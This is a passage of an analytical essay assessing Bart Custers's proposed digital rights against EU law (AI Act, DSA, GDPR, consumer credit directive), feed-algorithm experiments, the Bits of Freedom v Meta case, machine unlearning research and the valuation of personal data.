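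The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, added another right, to an explanation of certain decisions that involve AI. The Act bans some uses of AI and imposes strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists many of these, including systems for credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance. Article 86, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can cover decisions that humans make with the help of AI, and it applies only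 where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, left that date unchanged, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amended wording in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But those sections contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until that rule applies.

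The Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender that keeps using the same old system might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although its customers can still rely on the GDPR if the system decides without real human involvement.

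None of this rules out Custers's right not to know, because people have to ask for these explanations. But it does make his proposal look out of step with the law, which increasingly holds that people need to see hidden predictions so that they can contest them.

### How a feed holds on to old interests

Custers proposes a right to change your mind in response to the way platforms choose what to show people. If someone clicks on soccer stories, the system infers an interest in soccer and shows more of them. The person then has mostly soccer to click on, and those clicks appear to confirm the inference. If they later become interested in tennis, they will see few tennis stories and have little chance to reveal the new interest by clicking.

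In his 2019 essay, Custers describes how the same process can extend from the subjects a reader prefers to the reader's opinions. A preference for political news over sport is harmless, but the system may also learn which political slant the reader likes. People can then end up in a filter bubble, where they rarely see anything that contradicts their views, or an echo chamber, which amplifies what they already believe.

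Custers suggests that a right to change your mind might already be part of freedom of thought or freedom of expression. He doesn't mention that Article 9 of the ECHR expressly includes the freedom to change one's religion or belief. Its drafters were thinking of coercion, however, and a feed full of soccer doesn't coerce anyone into a belief. Custers also lists freedom of thought among the absolute rights, and courts are unlikely to treat poor recommendations as violating an absolute right. Freedom of expression is a better fit because it includes the freedom to receive information, and courts can weigh it against a platform's interests.

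Custers found literature on changing your mind only in contract law, where it can mean withdrawing from an agreement. He adds the qualification "if not too often" because contracts would be worthless if people could always back out. This qualification makes little sense for a feed, since nobody relies on a reader staying interested in a topic such as soccer.

### What feed experiments have found

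The argument depends on the claims that algorithms narrow what people see and that this makes it harder for them to change their minds. The best tests so far concern politics, and they support the first claim more than the second.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned some users a chronological feed for three months. On Facebook, this feed showed people more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which suggests that the algorithm had been narrowing their feeds somewhat. It also showed them more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Meta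 cooperated in the study, and critics later pointed out that it had temporarily changed its normal algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the results may not apply at other times.

Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the bubble more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). The median Facebook user got about half of their content from politically like-minded sources. Again during the 2020 campaign, the researchers cut this content by about a third for some of the 23,377 people in the experiment. None of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance to measure changed detectably.

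An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

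This supports Custers's concern, although X's algorithm changed people's minds, whereas his theory predicts that it would confirm what they already thought. The influence lasted after the algorithm was turned off, so a right to turn it off may come too late to help. None of the three experiments tested his example of someone who wants to read about a different sport, and a few weeks or months may be too short to detect the effects of a bubble that forms over years.

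### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already lets people leave the loop. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Article 27(3) requires platforms with several versions to let users switch at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible where the content appears. The European Commission proposed the option without profiling in December 2020, before Custers finished his article, but he doesn't discuss it.

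Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under these rules. Meta offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when people reopened them or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, shortly before the Dutch parliamentary elections, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in urgent proceedings that this breached Articles 27(3) and 38. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court reasoned that moving around an app is not a deliberate choice to return to profiling, and that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and make the option easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million.

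Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On appeal, Meta stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law and argued mainly that the matter wasn't urgent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that argument on 10 March in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). It held that the case protected users' freedom to gather information, which is part of freedom of expression. It upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had wanted €100 million.

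Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") reported that Meta appeared to be complying with every order, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. No higher court has yet ruled on what Articles 27(3) and 38 require, because Meta withdrew its main objections. Meta has announced that it will contest the breach in full proceedings.

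The case shows that ordinary legislation can protect something close to Custers's right, and that a private group can enforce it. But a feed without profiling does not fully solve the problem for someone who has changed his mind. If the soccer fan switches to a chronological feed of the accounts he follows, he will still see soccer, because he chose those accounts when he liked soccer. Fabbri also asks whether people will use the control. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, which gives some reason to doubt that they will.

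Someone who has moved on to tennis would get more from a profiled feed that adapts when they say their interests have changed. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy group, tested YouTube's controls with data from 22,722 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The DSA requires platforms to explain any options they offer for influencing recommendations, but it doesn't expressly require a "Not interested" button or set a standard for how well one must work. A right to change your mind could fill this gap, perhaps together with a way to erase the old profile.

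## The rights to a clean slate, to expiry dates and to know what data are worth

Custers proposes three rights over data that organisations already hold about people. The right to a clean digital slate would free people from parts of their past, and expiry dates would stop organisations from treating old data as current. The right to know what their data are worth would show people what they give up for "free" services.

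### How police data can feed on themselves

Custers's main example of why people need a clean slate is predictive policing. Police watch a neighbourhood they consider problematic, so they collect more data on its residents in their databases. Software that calculates risk from those databases then directs the police back to the same streets.

For example, suppose two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol records five offences a month wherever it goes. Six patrols start in Northside because of its reputation. Each month the software moves one patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences.

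| Month | Patrols in Northside | Patrols in Southside | Offences recorded in Northside | Offences recorded in Southside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |

After three months the database contains 105 offences for Northside and 45 for Southside, so Northside looks more than twice as dangerous. This result depends on the rule for assigning patrols. If the software divided patrols in proportion to recorded offences, Northside would keep six patrols indefinitely, and the original bias would neither grow nor correct itself. Under this rule, crimes that residents report themselves would bring the figures closer to the truth, because those reports don't depend on where the patrols are. Custers presents the loop as a thought experiment and cites no measurements of how strong it is in practice.

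Custers is right that the neighbourhood's residents would suffer from it. Police would check them more often even if they had done nothing wrong. The neighbourhood's reputation could lower house prices, which would make it harder for residents to move away, and the data might follow them for the rest of their lives.

But a clean slate for individuals would barely affect the loop. If one Northside resident had an offence removed, the total would fall from 105 to 104 and the police would keep sending patrols. To break the loop, the police would have to change how they collect the data or what they use them for.

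### Why Custers wants more than erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR already contains a right to erasure, but Custers thinks its popular name, the right to be forgotten, promises too much. People can have some of their data deleted in certain situations, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data. The organisation can refuse if, for example, the law requires it to keep the data. Article 17 doesn't apply to the policing example, because the GDPR doesn't cover police work on crime. A separate EU directive does, and its right to erasure is also limited.

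Custers adds that Article 17 is not a fundamental right, because it appears in ordinary legislation and is not absolute or nearly so. Only the first reason is convincing, because privacy and freedom of expression, which Custers himself gives as examples of relative rights, are still fundamental.

Custers's right to a clean slate would let people start over with a completely new digital identity. He compares them to released prisoners, whom criminal law considers sufficiently punished by their sentence, but who have a gap in their CV that may make employers hesitate if they explain it. New York State has a law against job discrimination based on criminal records, and Custers accepts that such laws may be enough for former prisoners. He wants the clean slate to cover much more, including a student's extravagance or an illness that someone has overcome. He thinks the right should perhaps be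 stronger for information about someone's youth, since children and adolescents learn partly by trial and error.

The comparison helps less in deciding when someone deserves a fresh start. A court fixes a prisoner's sentence after hearing the evidence, but nobody similarly decides how long a missed loan payment or an embarrassing photo should count against someone. Other people may also have good reasons to want the information. A lender can reasonably ask about last year's default, even if the borrower regrets it.

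Custers acknowledges that a clean slate would cause practical problems, though he doesn't list them. A new identity could not cancel debts or child support, so some authority would have to keep a secret register connecting old identities to new ones, and a leak would undo every fresh start. Companies and private individuals would also still have copies of the old data.

As a more modest fallback, Custers suggests that the law could, under certain conditions, stop others from linking particular past data to people who really need this protection. This is much more workable because the data need not be deleted. It is also close to what the EU's Court of Justice ordered in *Google Spain*, where the search engine had to stop showing certain pages in searches for a person's name but the pages stayed online. The fallback would add most if it also applied to organisations, such as insurers, that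 use old data to make decisions.

### Crime predictions and old cancer diagnoses

The EU has since restricted some uses of personal data without requiring anyone to delete the data. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of police software that predicts criminal behaviour using only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. According to another firm, Stevens & Bolton, the European Commission's guidelines include place of residence among the characteristics the ban covers.

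This helps someone whom the police would otherwise treat as a suspect because of their postcode. It doesn't stop the loop in Northside, because the ban covers predictions about individuals and the software there only predicts where crime will occur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not prohibit all crime forecasting.

The word "solely" limits the ban further. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* describes an exception for systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. Such facts may still reflect where the police looked, since an offence in Northside is more likely to enter the database than the same offence in Southside. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. As of about February 2026, the Future of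 Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action.

The EU's new consumer credit directive comes closer to a clean slate. Lenders sometimes require borrowers to take out insurance that repays the loan if they die or fall ill, and a history of cancer can make this insurance expensive or unavailable. The directive bars insurers from using a cancer diagnosis for a policy related to a credit agreement once a set period has passed since treatment ended. Each member state chooses the period, up to 15 years, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits*. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Most of it does not cover credit agreements that already existed on that date, according to the text on Lawplayer.

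Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, calls this rule the "Right to be Forgotten" in its *Circular in Relation to Directive EU 20232225* (2025), but the hospital keeps its records and the insurer just may not use the diagnosis. This is almost exactly Custers's fallback, applied to one of his own examples, an illness that someone has overcome. It also shows how narrow such a rule may have to be before legislators will accept it. It covers one group of diseases and one kind of insurance, and a person who finishes treatment at 31 may have to wait until 46 in a country that chooses the maximum waiting period.

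### Deleting data from a trained model

Erasure becomes harder once a company has used the data to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings slightly for each example, and deleting the original file does not undo those adjustments. The company can remove the data's influence by retraining the model without them, but this is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore developed "machine unlearning", a set of methods for removing the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch.

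In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods for removing knowledge from language models while trying to preserve their other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the models' parameters less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because the methods had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

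Even perfect unlearning might not be enough. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that a model may still produce the unwanted information by inferring it from what remains. A company can filter the model's answers instead, but the information may still be inside the model.

Unlearning would make little difference to many of the decisions that worry Custers, though. Suppose a bank trains a credit model on a million customers and one of them has her data removed. The model will have learned almost the same patterns from everyone else, and it will still give her a low score if the bank enters her old default when she applies. A clean slate would help her only if the bank also stopped using the default as an input, as insurers must now ignore old cancer diagnoses. Unlearning matters more when a model has memorised facts about a person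 and can reveal them to strangers.

### Data with a best-before date

Custers compares data to milk and bread because data also go out of date, as when people move house, change their names when they marry or take up new hobbies. He therefore suggests attaching an expiry date to data as metadata (data that describe other data). The metadata could also include a confidence interval to show how reliable the information is.

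Often no one can know in advance when a piece of information will become outdated. For such cases Custers suggests adding a date of origin, which would at least warn a user that an address dates from 1985. For hobbies and preferences he suggests an extendable limit of three or five years. Suppose a shop records in March 2026 that a customer likes camping and sets a five-year limit. The shop may assume that this is correct until March 2031, but after that it must assume that the information is wrong unless someone has reconfirmed it.

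The GDPR already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to tell people how long the data will be stored. But a customer often has to notice a mistake and ask for a correction. The presumption would shift that burden to the organisation, which is the most useful part of the proposal.

Presuming that old data are wrong would work badly for some kinds of data. A date of birth doesn't expire, and a hospital that presumed a five-year-old record of a penicillin allergy to be wrong could kill the patient. The presumption suits preferences and advertising profiles, where a mistake does little harm. The law would also have to define reconfirmation. If a click counted, a soccer fan whose feed shows him mostly soccer would keep renewing his outdated profile.

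Expiry dates would not stop the policing loop either. If the software in the example used only the latest month's data, police would record 40 offences in Northside and 10 in Southside in the third month. That is a bigger gap than in the full database, because the oldest data were the least distorted.

Custers does not discuss who would bear the burden of reconfirmation. Companies would have to send the requests, and their customers would have to answer them. Someone with 100 online accounts and a five-year limit on each would get about 20 requests a year, and might soon approve them all without reading them. Large platforms could ask whenever people logged in, while a small shop might have to write to customers who had not visited for years. Companies would also benefit from the answers, because up-to-date data are worth more to advertisers, as Custers has written elsewhere. It would be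 fairer to let data expire when people don't reply, so that companies that want fresh data have to give people a good reason to reply.

Custers had proposed a similar expiry date for consent in a 2016 article, "Click here to consent forever", and in 2022 he mentioned a period of three or five years. People usually consent to the use of their data when they register for a service, and companies rarely ask again. The GDPR already lets people withdraw consent at any time, but few do. With an expiry date, a company would lose its permission if the person did nothing. An expiry date for consent is easier to apply than one for data, because nobody has to guess when a fact will stop being true. It would not affect data that a company may use without consent, for example to meet a legal obligation.

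### A price tag for personal data

Custers argues that people can see the price of a washing machine but aren't told the value of the data they give a free social network. He took this argument from *Pricing Privacy*, a 2018 article he wrote with the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri. They proposed requiring companies to tell people the price of their data whenever it is relevant to a transaction. They would add this duty to Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, and data protection authorities would publish guidelines on prices and check compliance. Custers had therefore already suggested wording for this right and proposed putting it in ordinary legislation.

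Malgieri and Custers argue that people who see a price for their data will understand their power in the market and pay more attention to what happens to the data. They offer thin evidence that a price would raise awareness, citing research on energy-efficiency labels and on carbon dioxide labels for cars. A very low price could have the opposite effect.

Estimates from 2013 valued basic details such as age, gender and location at 0.05 cents per person. They valued the data of someone shopping for a car at about 0.21 cents, and information about certain health conditions at about 26 cents. For most people, the total was less than a dollar, although a company can sell the same data many times.

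Other methods give different answers. One starts from the cost of personalised advertisements on Facebook, about 0.05 to 0.10 cents each. A user who sees 20 a day brings in 1 to 2 cents a day, or 30 to 60 cents a month. Another divides Facebook's 2015 revenue of $17.93 billion by its 1.59 billion users, which gives about $11 a year, or just under a dollar a month. Malgieri and Custers find the similarity of these two results reassuring. But both methods count the full price of the advertisements, including what Facebook could have earned without personal data, and both produce averages, which are a poor guide to the value of any one user's data.

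Researchers can also ask people what their data are worth to them. Morando, Iemma and Raiteri (2014) reviewed such experiments in *Privacy evaluation* and found that valuations depend on the context and that what people say conflicts with what they do. They also suggest treating personal data as a bundle rather than a single good.

Much of the value of personal data comes from combining them. Knowing only that someone is called John, or only that someone is male, is worth nothing to an advertiser, but knowing that John is a married 35-year-old doctor who likes baseball is worth something. There is no obvious way to divide that value among the individual facts. Custers also asks whether people are entitled to the value that a company adds by combining and analysing their data. Malgieri and Custers accept that any method will sometimes be wrong and think an imperfect estimate is better than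 none. That is doubtful if the company makes the estimate, because, as they recognise, it has a reason to understate the value of people's data.

An accurate price would create a different problem. Data about rich people, or people about to have a baby, are worth more because these people are likely to spend more. Poorer people would learn that companies consider them less valuable, and companies might offer richer customers better deals to get their data. Malgieri and Custers reply that personalised prices can also favour poorer customers, who are more sensitive to price, and that discrimination and competition law should deal with the remaining problems. Although the right would not create this inequality, it might make it seem normal.

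### Whether people can pay with data

The moral objection is that privacy is a fundamental right and should not have a price. In 2018, Malgieri and Custers answered that people cannot sell their privacy, because they always keep their rights over their data, including the right to withdraw consent.

In *Priceless data*, Custers and Malgieri (2022) stress that their 2018 proposal to inform people of the value of their data did not endorse trading those data. They do not withdraw the proposal. In 2018, they had argued that showing a price was safe because people cannot legally give up their data rights. They now argue that the same rule prevents data from working as payment at all.

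Someone who "pays" for a social network with data can withdraw consent after using the service. Custers and Malgieri compare this to a customer who buys a car, drives it away and takes back the money a month later. One could object that it is more like cancelling a newspaper subscription, because the service stops when the payment does. They reply that people can also have their data erased, or restrict its use, and still keep the service. They concede that people rarely withdraw consent in practice, but argue that the possibility alone creates legal uncertainty for companies. They take no position on whether people should own their data, but they think the EU has to choose between treating data protection as a fundamental right and building an economy on trade in personal data.

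If they are right, "price" is the wrong word for what Custers wants companies to disclose. A company could instead tell people how much it expects to earn from their data, which would give them the same information without implying that they had sold anything.

### Consent or pay

Some companies now put a price next to the free service through "consent or pay" offers, in which users either agree to profiling for advertisements or pay for a subscription. The idea is older than the term. In 2014 the American telecoms company AT&T charged $99 a month for internet access, or $70 if the customer let it monitor their browsing, according to IPdigIT's *Putting a price on privacy* (2014).

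Malgieri and Custers had concluded in 2018 that such a choice was incompatible with the GDPR. They reasoned that consent must be free and that people must be able to withdraw it without suffering for it, which is impossible if they then have to pay or leave. The law has turned out to be less strict. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about Meta that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta introduced a subscription for Facebook and Instagram that November. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2024 that large platforms will usually not obtain valid consent if they only let users choose between consenting and paying. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the model under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. Meta then agreed to offer EU users a free version with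 less personalised advertising from January 2026.

Prices for avoiding profiling depend on what a company thinks people will pay, so they are not the price tag on data that Custers asked for. A company that prefers users' consent also has a reason to set these prices high. Meta first charged €9.99 a month on the web. A year later, under pressure from regulators, it cut the price to €5.99, though its users' data had not lost 40% of their value. AT&T's discount for monitoring rose from $29 to as much as $62 when customers also took video services.

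An ad-free subscription also has to replace all the advertising revenue from a user, including the part that doesn't depend on personal data. If a platform earns €6 a month by showing a user profiled advertisements and would earn €2 with unprofiled ones, the personal data add €4, but the subscription has to bring in €6 for the platform to earn the same. Researchers can estimate this difference. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites research by Wernerfelt and colleagues showing that advertisements on Meta sell for more when they use data from outside Meta, such as a web search for flights. A user who saw the €4 beside the subscription price would at least know how much of the fee had nothing to do with their data.
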